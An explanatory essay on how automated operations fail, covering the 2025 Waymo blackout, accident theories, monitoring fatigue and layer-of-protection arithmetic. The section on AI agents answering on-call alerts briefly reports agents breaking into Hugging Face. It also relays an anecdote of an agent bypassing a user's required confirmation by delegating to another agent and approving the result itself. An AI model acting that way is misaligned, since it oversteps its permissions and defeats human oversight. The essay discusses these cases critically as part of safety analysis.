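# How automated operations fail when rules are brittle, monitors are overloaded and fallbacks do not work

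## Rules, monitors and fallbacks, and how a small fault grows

Many organisations let software act on their operations, meaning the continuous running of a service or plant such as a vehicle fleet, hospital ward, trading desk or cloud platform. This automation ranges from old, simple devices, such as a valve that opens above a set pressure, to recent AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using tools, for instance to run commands or change records. Organisations usually rely on three protections: rules that limit what the automation does, people who watch it, and a fallback for when it fails. Any of these can fail, and a fault it should have contained may then grow into a stoppage, a loss or an accident.

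### Four ways to embed automation

Automation is embedded in operations when the daily work depends on it. How much people still do varies. Some automation only advises, as when a program suggests a dose and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. Some acts only after approval, as when an AI agent prepares a command and runs it once an engineer has agreed. Some acts unless stopped, as when a cloud platform's software might give ten minutes' notice that it will restart a server and go ahead if no engineer cancels. Some acts alone, like a trading program that places thousands of orders without human approval for each one.

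These arrangements differ in what happens when the person does not answer. Advice goes unused, and a request for approval holds up the work until somebody deals with it. An action that needs no approval goes ahead unexamined. When staff are overworked, therefore, work that needs approval is delayed and actions that don't need it go unchecked. A single system can also switch between arrangements from one minute to the next, as Waymo's cars do.

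### The three protections

A rule is any fixed condition that determines what automation does, such as a threshold, a line of code, a learned classifier's cut-off or a written instruction to an AI agent. A brittle rule works in the conditions it was designed for and fails abruptly outside them.

In this section, "monitor" means a person whose job is to watch automation and step in, and "automatic check" means a screening system. Monitors become less effective in several ways, together called "monitoring fatigue". They detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on (the vigilance decrement), check reliable automation less than its real failure rate warrants (complacency), respond less to alarms when there are too many, and approve requests by habit after a long run of harmless ones (approval fatigue). Even alert and conscientious monitors can fail when they get more work than they have time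 to do.

A fallback is the person, backup system, manual procedure or safe stop that takes over when automation fails. The takeover is the moment when a person resumes control. In a safe stop, the system halts or moves to a state that its designers assume, perhaps wrongly, is harmless.

"Escalation" has two senses, which texts on automation often mix. It can mean that a small fault grows into a larger one, or that a worker or a machine passes a case to somebody with more authority, as in Waymo's "clear escalation pathways". Here, "escalation" means only the growth of a fault, and "referral" means passing a decision from automation to a person. The distinction matters because referrals can cause escalation, as they did in San Francisco in December 2025.

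### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 1,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On 20 December, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, or 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area.

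Waymo programmed its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, where each vehicle halts and then proceeds in turn. But a car that otherwise acts alone sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer, as Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state bodies that license robotaxis. In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo said it had set up these confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages.

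According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the remote workers respond to specific requests and give advice that the car's software can use or reject. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A remote worker would therefore normally learn that a car was waiting when the car's request reached the front of the queue.

For what happened on the streets, a detailed official record is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on 13 February on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well. Put together with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

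| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the earliest dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts to call cars back, because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual volume and answers slow down | Waymo |
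| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a street near a working fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars | SFMTA |

Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The fire crew encountered a stopped car at 2:20, so at least one was in the way well before the surge in requests. The city did not record why that car had stopped, so the encounter does not disprove Waymo's claim.

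When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows and each new request waits longer than the one before. Each waiting car meanwhile stood in a junction or a traffic lane, and some robotaxis blocked others. Waymo lists congestion among the causes of its cars' stops that day, so stalled cars probably helped cause more stalls, although no one can measure this effect from the published figures.

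Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars in the area. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, while the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

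Waymo prefers to cite the more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully that day. This figure is good evidence that the four-way-stop rule itself worked. But it cannot be combined with the 1,593 stops to calculate a failure rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals and Waymo did not separate crossings that a car made unaided from those it made after waiting for an answer.

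Waymo's telephone line for first responders, meant to help when a car got stuck, also slowed down. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, as SFCTA recorded, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests for remote assistance. The mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive. The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. But it acknowledges that its staff had more urgent work than keeping records, and that it cannot cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout.

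### Competing explanations

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have problems. The timeline Waymo published after he spoke mostly supports him. About 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. The heaviest reports came after the suspension, which suggests that a fleet already stuck in traffic takes hours to clear and that the decision to stop has to come early.

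Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the federal road safety regulator, rejected that description in Axios, saying "California loses power all the time". Both views have some merit. A single dark signal was an ordinary event, and the rule worked for it, but Waymo had not prepared for hundreds of cars reaching dark signals on the same evening. The confirmation step was therefore the brittle part, though it had been harmless while the fleet was small.

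In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a scholar of the law of automated driving, questions what counts as a safe stop. He has argued for years that the industry's standard on driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car cannot continue. In his view, a car that pauses in a moving lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that still depends on a person to take over. He also suspected poor handling of the queue of requests. Sorting and assigning them badly can cause spiralling delays, worse than those from a staff shortage alone, and clearing a jam may require freeing one particular car before the others.

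It is still unclear whether lost connections contributed to the delays. Several experts suspected at the time that the blackout had cut the cellular links between cars and remote staff. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly agreed, saying that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its January filing, Waymo gave only the volume of requests as the reason. The cause matters because more staff would shorten a queue but would not help a car that has lost its connection.

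The number of staff on duty that evening is not public. In February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day, when few cars need help at once. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to discuss the ratio. They told the city's supervisors that the company could increase remote assistance to meet demand, but did not say how many staff it had added.

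### What Waymo and its regulators have changed

Waymo reported two changes aimed at the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces how many confirmations they request. Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to triage problems by urgency. These are the company's own descriptions. At the hearing, it would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages into its software.

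California's rules go further on that point. Adopted on 28 April, they require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department, the other state licensing body, can also limit the size of a company's fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

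A state law enacted on 30 September, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), addresses the queue. From July 2028 companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, tell local authorities at once about a fleetwide failure, and send technicians to cars that remote staff cannot recover. An earlier version required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio ignores how often cars need help, and the official digest of the enacted law does not mention the ratio. The objection is sound, but the average rate of requests would also have been a poor guide to how many remote workers were needed on the evening of 20 December.

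A storm on 18 November 2026 gave an early indication of how Waymo now reacts. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record, the company paused service at about 11 am and said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The earlier reaction is only weak evidence that the new measures work, because a forecast storm is easier to handle than a sudden blackout.

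### Do the protections fail separately or together?

An organisation that counts three protections usually assumes that if one fails, the others will still hold. In San Francisco, a power cut left the cars uncertain how to proceed at many junctions at once, flooded the remote staff with referrals, turned the safe stop into an obstruction and tied up the hotline. It also affected Waymo's own facilities. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition disables several protections at once. But the hotline had also failed without a blackout. On 8 June 2025 dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in all, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. One case cannot show whether protections usually fail together or separately, which determines how much safety a second and third protection add.

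Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and each has limits. Theories of accidents describe how protections could fail together, but not how often they do. Calculations supply numbers, but are useful only if the assumed workloads and failure rates can be defended. Tests of rules measure how sharply performance drops in the conditions the tester chose. Experiments on monitors can isolate a cause, such as the length of a watch, but usually in a simpler setting than a real control room. Alarm and approval records come from real work, but often don't show whether a dismissed warning was true. Studies of takeovers and backup procedures measure whether a fallback works when people need it, although participants who expect a drill may do better than staff caught by surprise. Accident investigations can trace the whole chain from fault to disaster, but they are selected from cases where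 the protections failed. Incident reports on AI systems share that bias, and many come from the company whose system failed. Trials of remedies come closest to what an operator wants to know, but a remedy that improves one protection may put more strain on another. Much of this evidence comes from aviation, medicine, process plants, finance and power, where the automation often does a narrower job than an AI agent, so applying each finding to AI agents requires a separate argument.

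## What theories of accidents and supervision predict

Researchers who studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and chemical works developed theories of how protections fail long before driverless taxis existed. Such a theory is easy to fit to a single accident afterwards, so a harder test is to derive a prediction from it and ask which observations would count against that prediction.

### Normal accidents

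The American sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) after preparing a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. He concluded that better training or equipment could not have prevented the accident, because it resulted from two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. He explained both at length in his book *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984.

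Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, or that operators see too rarely to recognise. People cannot work out what is happening during such an interaction. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly and rigidly that people can do little to intervene. They cannot pause the process, reorder its steps or isolate a failed part, and they can rely only on the spare equipment and staff that designers provided in advance. Both properties vary in degree, and even in the most complex systems, most interactions are ordinary and planned.

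Perrow illustrates complexity with the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place and deeper than it was. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. No one was watching for oil to reach the engine room from the hull because the ship's design included no such path.

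Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because a system with both properties will sooner or later have one, however hard people try to prevent it. He does not mean that they are frequent.

He argues that extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can break or affect its neighbours. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that engineers had created potential common-cause failures by adding components to prevent them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed there as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. Part of the core melted, and the operators did not restart the reactor until 1970. Waymo's confirmation step was similarly added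 as a precaution and became the bottleneck.

Perrow was equally doubtful about adding warnings. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling water too early, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo about the mistake, but it stalled inside the company. The commission treated this as a failure of communication. Perrow replied that the manager concerned had more urgent matters to deal with, and that the memo looked decisive only in hindsight. Utilities were already sending about 2,000 reports of significant events a year to the regulator, which had no adequate way to analyse them.

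Dulac and colleagues, safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accept Perrow's argument about redundancy but reject his pessimism. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers, and that many others make a system simpler, such as replacing a hazardous material, separating parts that need not interact, or shaping connectors so they can't be plugged in wrongly. Designers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of all the ways it might sink. Perrow partly agreed, since he credited air traffic control with reducing both its complexity and its coupling.

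A more serious problem is that Perrow's theory of normal accidents is difficult to refute. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recalled predicting in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would happen within ten years. Chernobyl fulfilled that forecast in 1986, and Fukushima followed in 2011. But he did not count either as a normal accident, because their managers had not tried hard to be safe. If the theory excludes every accident with bad management, very few accidents remain that could test it.

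A narrower, more testable prediction is that rules fail in clusters at their limits. Designers write rules for conditions they foresee, and the environment, as Perrow notes, acts on many parts of a system at once. An unforeseen condition will therefore tend to push several rules, or many copies of one rule, past their limits together. David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people work with automation, also expects the failure to be abrupt, which he calls brittleness in *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018). It would count against the prediction if rules failed together no more often than chance would produce, or if their performance declined gradually enough that people had time to notice.

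### Organisations with few accidents

Some organisations run hazardous operations for years with hardly any disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying these organisations in the mid-1980s, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the research, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, lists the three organisations they mainly studied: the federal air traffic control system, the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and the grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility whose substation burned in San Francisco in 2025.

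According to Dulac and colleagues, the researchers credited these high-reliability organisations with four practices. Leaders give safety the same priority as performance, and everyone agrees on this. The organisation sets central standards but leaves staff free to act locally. Staff study near misses as well as accidents. The organisation also keeps generous redundancy. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from the structure of these organisations to their members' habits of mind. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* traces the term for these habits, "collective mindfulness", to their paper. People in such organisations look for signs of failure while things are going well, distrust simple explanations and keep track of front-line work. They also let whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

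Practice matters a great deal in this account. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described constant training on the carriers, where sailors rotate continually. This suggests that fallbacks keep working if people rehearse them and decay if they go unused. The prediction would lose support if backup procedures that nobody had tried for years worked as often, when needed, as those that staff practised every month.

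In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear arsenal, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan tested the high-reliability school's ideas against Perrow's. The arsenal seemed to support the school, since there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. But Sagan found many close calls, including some in which a safety measure added to the danger. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed a few miles from the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force flew bombers near Thule so that, if contact with the base failed, a crew could report whether it was still there. Had the aircraft hit the base, commanders could have lost the radar and the crew checking on it at once, just as they would have in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that the military often learned little from such events because units had reasons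 to play them down.

La Porte and Rochlin answered in 1994 that they had described how certain organisations worked and had never claimed that these could not fail. They considered the two theories complementary. Their answer is reasonable, but a description of successful organisations does not show how many accidents their practices prevent. The researchers had picked organisations with good records and had not compared them with similar ones that failed.

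Dulac and colleagues make the more damaging objection that the organisations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Their safety therefore supports Perrow's theory, and is little evidence of what would protect a system without such slack. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The Space Shuttle programme, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers in force, each allowing flights despite a potential problem with a critical component that engineers had not fully resolved.

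### Why supervision gets harder

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examines automation from the operator's point of view. In the process plants of the time, computers often handled normal running and people dealt with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and the automation makes both jobs harder.

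Physical skill fades without use, so veteran operators who have spent years watching a screen may control the process like beginners when they have to take over. Skilled operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly, while beginners overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Veterans who overcorrect then have trouble telling whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own correction. Their knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Researchers have since measured such losses of skill, in pilots for example.

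Operators who take over from automation also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they would for normal operation.

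This problem was hard to see in early automated plants because the people watching them had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments from the 1940s, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person monitoring it cannot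 check each decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that person has little basis for overruling it.

It follows that as automation fails less often, the people monitoring it would get worse at catching failures and miss a larger share of those that still occur. The prediction would be wrong if people watching a system that failed once a year caught its failures as reliably as people watching one that failed every day. Accidents could still become less frequent as automation improves, because there would be fewer failures to miss. A monitor who catches half of 2 failures misses 1, while a monitor who catches 90% of 100 failures misses 10.

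Bainbridge's short paper argues from other people's studies, most of them about dials and control loops. Reading an AI agent's log or approving its commands differs from watching a dial because the material changes constantly and the monitor has to understand it. Her half-hour limit on sustained attention may therefore not apply to this work, but her point about decisions that nobody can check in real time applies more strongly.

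She recommended that the plant shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. If a failure develops within seconds and engineers cannot build a reliable automatic response, she thought they should build the process only if the consequences of failure were acceptable. The most successful automated systems rarely need people to intervene, so they may require the most spending on operator training.

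### Why the work peaks at the worst moment

In *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (2000), Woods and Emily Patterson argue that operators have to think more and coordinate more as a problem becomes more severe. A fault disturbs one part of a process and then others connected to it. Each disturbance changes the readings and may set off alarms, so operators have more to watch and more possible explanations to test. They must revise their plans while carrying them out. They also need help from specialists and have to tell everyone the fault might affect.

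In one example of this sequence, controllers noticed a few minutes into a space shuttle's ascent that an auxiliary power unit was losing hydraulic fluid. They calculated that the leak was below the limit for aborting, so the mission continued. Before the shuttle reached orbit, they also briefed the flight director, decided to shut down the power units in a different order to learn more about the leak, and told the astronauts about the change. Then the engineers who had designed the units and the controllers of other affected systems wanted information. A series of meetings followed on whether to change the plans for re-entry and for docking with the Mir space station.

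Automation can add to this load. Woods and Patterson use the term "clumsy automation", which the researcher Earl Wiener coined for systems that save work in quiet periods and create it in busy ones. The diagnostic AI programs of the 1980s were clumsy in this way, because they worked out an answer and then displayed an explanation all at once, just when operators were handling several problems. Operators had to stop and compare the explanation with everything else on their screens, so many ignored the program. Designers tend not to discover such defects because emergencies are rare and people work around a bad tool in ways that hide its faults.

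Woods and Patterson's account predicts that demand peaks when capacity is lowest. Real incidents in which staff kept answering as quickly while the fault spread as they had at the start would count against this. The shuttle case comes close, because mission control coped, but its preparation was unusual. Controllers listened to one another over shared voice channels, so one message informed many people, and staff on call studied the mission before anything went wrong. The prediction is therefore conditional and should hold wherever an organisation has not arranged in advance for extra people who already understand the situation, as Waymo's queue and hotline both suggest.

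### Should AI agents answer the first alert?

A dispute in August 2026 applied these ideas to AI agents. At software companies, on-call engineers take turns answering automatic alerts at any hour. Boris Tane, a software engineer, argued in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that AI agents should answer first. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he is building a product that would do so.

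Tane argues that companies set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers too often, and so miss weak signals, such as a gradual 3% rise in response time. An agent does not tire, and could run thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty. It would close false alarms and record its reasons. For a real fault, it would investigate several explanations in parallel, then either apply an automatic fix or propose a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. It would refer a case to a person only for something "genuinely novel", and would supply the evidence it had gathered.

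Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He considers an agent on call to be a form of control automation, and an unusually complex one. He accepts that this complexity is useful because, by Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, a controller that has to handle more situations needs more internal variety. But the complexity also makes the combined system harder for people to understand, which matters when the system reaches a state that the agent cannot handle.

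Hochstein expects agents to fix many outages successfully. He fears the outage in which an agent does not recognise its limits, tries a repair and makes matters worse. Engineers would join only after several failed attempts. They would face the original fault, which was already too hard for the agent, and everything the agent had changed. They might also have to work against an agent that was still making changes. More capable models do not reassure him, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex without becoming more human. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, pursued their goal by means no reasonable colleague would have used.

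The two men disagree mainly about whether an agent will hand over in time. Tane's design assumes the agent can tell a novel fault from a familiar one before it acts. There is little systematic evidence either way. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, relays a discouraging anecdote. A user told an AI agent to confirm a change with him before making it, but the agent passed the work to a second agent and then approved the result itself in the user's place. Older automation also often needed people. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Courtney Nash examined 189 software incidents involving automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. That figure probably overstates how often automation needs help, because faults that software repairs unaided seldom lead to incident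 reports. It also predates the agents Tane has in mind.

Tane suggests that teams test an agent by giving it read-only access, pointing it at their noisiest alert for two weeks, and counting how often engineers conclude anything that the agent had not. This would show whether the agent handles routine alerts well, but it would show little about the outage that Hochstein fears, since the noisiest alert is the one whose causes are most familiar. The agent also posts its view before any engineer looks, so engineers who trust it may simply agree.

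Bainbridge's argument poses a problem for Tane's plan even if agents hand over promptly. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. If agents take the routine alerts, engineers will sleep better but get less of that experience, and the cases that reach them will be the hardest. A team could limit the danger Hochstein describes by letting agents investigate freely but change nothing without approval, but its engineers would then have to judge repairs to a system they no longer work on every day. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare the longest outages at companies with and without agents as first responders, because a shorter average outage could hide a few much worse ones.

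## Calculating the protection that monitors and fallbacks give

Perrow, Bainbridge and Woods all give reasons to expect protections to fail when people most need them, but their theories do not show how much safety an operation loses as a result. Arithmetic can give an estimate of that loss, but the estimate is only as accurate as the failure rates used.

### Layers of protection

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis, a method that the American Center for Chemical Process Safety and companies such as Dow developed in the 1990s. They first estimate how many demands there will be in a year. A demand is an occasion when something goes wrong and a protection has to stop it. A protection's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work on such an occasion. If the protections fail independently of one another, the accident rate is the number of demands a year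 multiplied by each protection's probability of failure on demand.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards quickly produces a very small number. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reprints an example from a November 2000 draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. In the example, engineers expect a reactor's condenser to lose its cooling water once in ten years, which could raise the pressure until a column bursts and catches fire. They assign a failure probability of 0.1 to each of four safeguards: control of ignition sources, automatic temperature control, an operator who responds to an alarm, and restricted access to the area. They assign 0.01 to a relief valve. Multiplying these figures gives a predicted rate of one such accident in ten million years. Nobody could check that prediction against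 experience, and it depends entirely on the assumption that the five layers fail independently.

Some invented numbers show what happens when they don't. Suppose an operation has 10 demands a year. A monitor sees each one first, and a fallback takes over if the monitor misses it. In ordinary conditions the monitor misses 10% of demands and the fallback fails 1% of the time. But 5% of demands come in a crisis, when the monitor has too much to do and the fallback has lost some of what it needs to work. The monitor then misses 80% and the fallback fails half the time. The accident rate has two parts:

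- Ordinary conditions: 10 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0095 accidents a year
- Crises: 10 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 accidents a year

The total is about 0.21 accidents a year, or roughly one every five years. Crises account for over 95% of the accidents but only 5% of the demands.

An analyst with complete records could still badly underestimate the accident rate. The records would show that the monitor missed 13.5% of all demands and that the fallback failed on 3.45% of them. Multiplying these two averages by 10 demands a year gives 0.047 accidents a year, or one every 21 years. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them gives too low a rate because the fallback is most likely to fail on the demands that the monitor misses. Once the monitor has missed a demand, the fallback fails 15.5% of the time, more than four times its average. An analyst who had tested both protections only on ordinary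 days would underestimate the rate even more, predicting one accident a century.

Separating ordinary days from crises also changes which improvement is worth making. Halving the monitor's miss rate on ordinary days through better training would lower the total only from 0.21 to 0.205, while halving the fallback's failure rate in a crisis would lower it to 0.11. A third protection that failed 10% of the time on ordinary days and half the time in a crisis would roughly halve the accident rate, but the usual calculation would show a tenfold reduction.

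### How much credit an operator gets

The 10% miss rate invented for the monitor matches what process-safety guidance normally allows for a human operator. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. A company that has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may be able to claim one in a hundred, but no better.

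A second guide, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, tells inspectors to treat an alarm with an operator's response as reducing risk by up to a factor of ten. If a company claims more, the whole chain from sensor to operator to valve counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet much stricter requirements. For such alarms, HSE's guidance on control systems lists a simple written response that never varies, independence from the ordinary control system, and a verified statement of the operator's workload.

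The draft standard that Frederickson reprinted also gives a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. It gives 0.01 for a trained person under no stress and 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress. The hypothetical crisis figure of 0.8 falls within that range. An engineer who enters 0.1 for every alarm therefore assumes that emergencies do not put operators under much stress.

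The standards allow so little credit because operators may not be independent of the other protection layers. A layer has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act without relying on another layer. Colin Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory who reviewed many of these analyses, pointed out in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016) that operators usually run the process as well as protect it. They may read the same sensor as the control system, stop the flow with a valve that belongs to another layer, or have other work to do when the alarm sounds. In any of these cases, HSE would reject the claim that the operator is an independent layer. When a company counts the ordinary control system as a layer, the standard also limits its credit to reducing risk by a factor of less than ten, and British industry guidance treats operators' actions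 as part of that system.

The figure of 0.1 for an operator's response is thus a convention about what a company may claim, but companies often use it as if someone had measured it at their site. After a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, British fuel companies had to analyse their own overfill protections. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of these analyses and found that companies usually copied the figure from the standard without supporting evidence.

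In 11 of the 15 analyses, a high-level alarm and a second, higher alarm were counted as separate layers, although both relied on an operator's response. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, engineers should not take credit for the operator more than once. Many companies also failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller appeared to serve more than one. One company claimed credit for alarms that depended on a tank gauge, although it had listed the failure of that gauge as a possible cause of the overflow. Chambers and colleagues assessed documents and did not visit the sites, so some of the protections may have been better than the paperwork suggested.

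*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) shows how to handle a shared gauge, using a fictitious petrol tank with values typical of those that companies submit. A ship fills the tank 50 times a year. The crew and operators connect the wrong tank once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year. Three protections each fail with probability 0.1: an alarm with an operator's response, a second operator's independent check and an automatic shut-off. An explosion like Buncefield's also needs calm weather (probability 0.03) and ignition (0.8), so this mistake leads to about six explosions per million years.

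If the cause is instead a stuck gauge, the alarm that depends on it does not sound. Chambers therefore gives the alarm and its operator a failure probability of 1, which counts them as no protection. Using 0.1 would have made the estimate for a stuck gauge ten times too low. The five causes he considers add up to about 22 explosions per million years, roughly 220 times his target. Designing only for the worst cause would have provided too little protection, because any of the five can make the tank overflow.

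Companies that use the method differ widely in how much they credit alarms with reducing risk. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference abstract, reported that some give alarms no credit and others claim a hundredfold reduction.

A problem similar to the stuck gauge can arise when an engineer approves an AI agent's commands, because the engineer may see only the agent's own description of what a command will do. If the agent has misunderstood its task, that description will probably contain the same mistake. Under Chambers's rule, the engineer's approval would get no credit as protection against such a fault unless the engineer had another source of information.

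### Two backups that share a weakness

Organisations often install a second backup in case the first one fails. How much this helps depends on how often somebody tests the backups and on how many of their failures have a common cause.

In another example with invented numbers, two standby generators each break down at a rate L of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. They are tested every year (T = 1 year), and nobody notices a breakdown until the next test. The chance that a given generator has broken down by time t after a test is about Lt. This chance rises from zero just after a test to LT just before the next, so the average is LT/2, or 0.01.

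If the generators fail independently, the chance that both are broken at time t is about (Lt)². *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*, a chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows that this averages (LT)²/3 over the year. That is 0.00013, so the second generator appears to make the backup 75 times more reliable. The average is higher than the (LT)²/4 found by squaring one generator's average, because staff test both generators on the same day and both are therefore most likely to be broken late in the year between tests.

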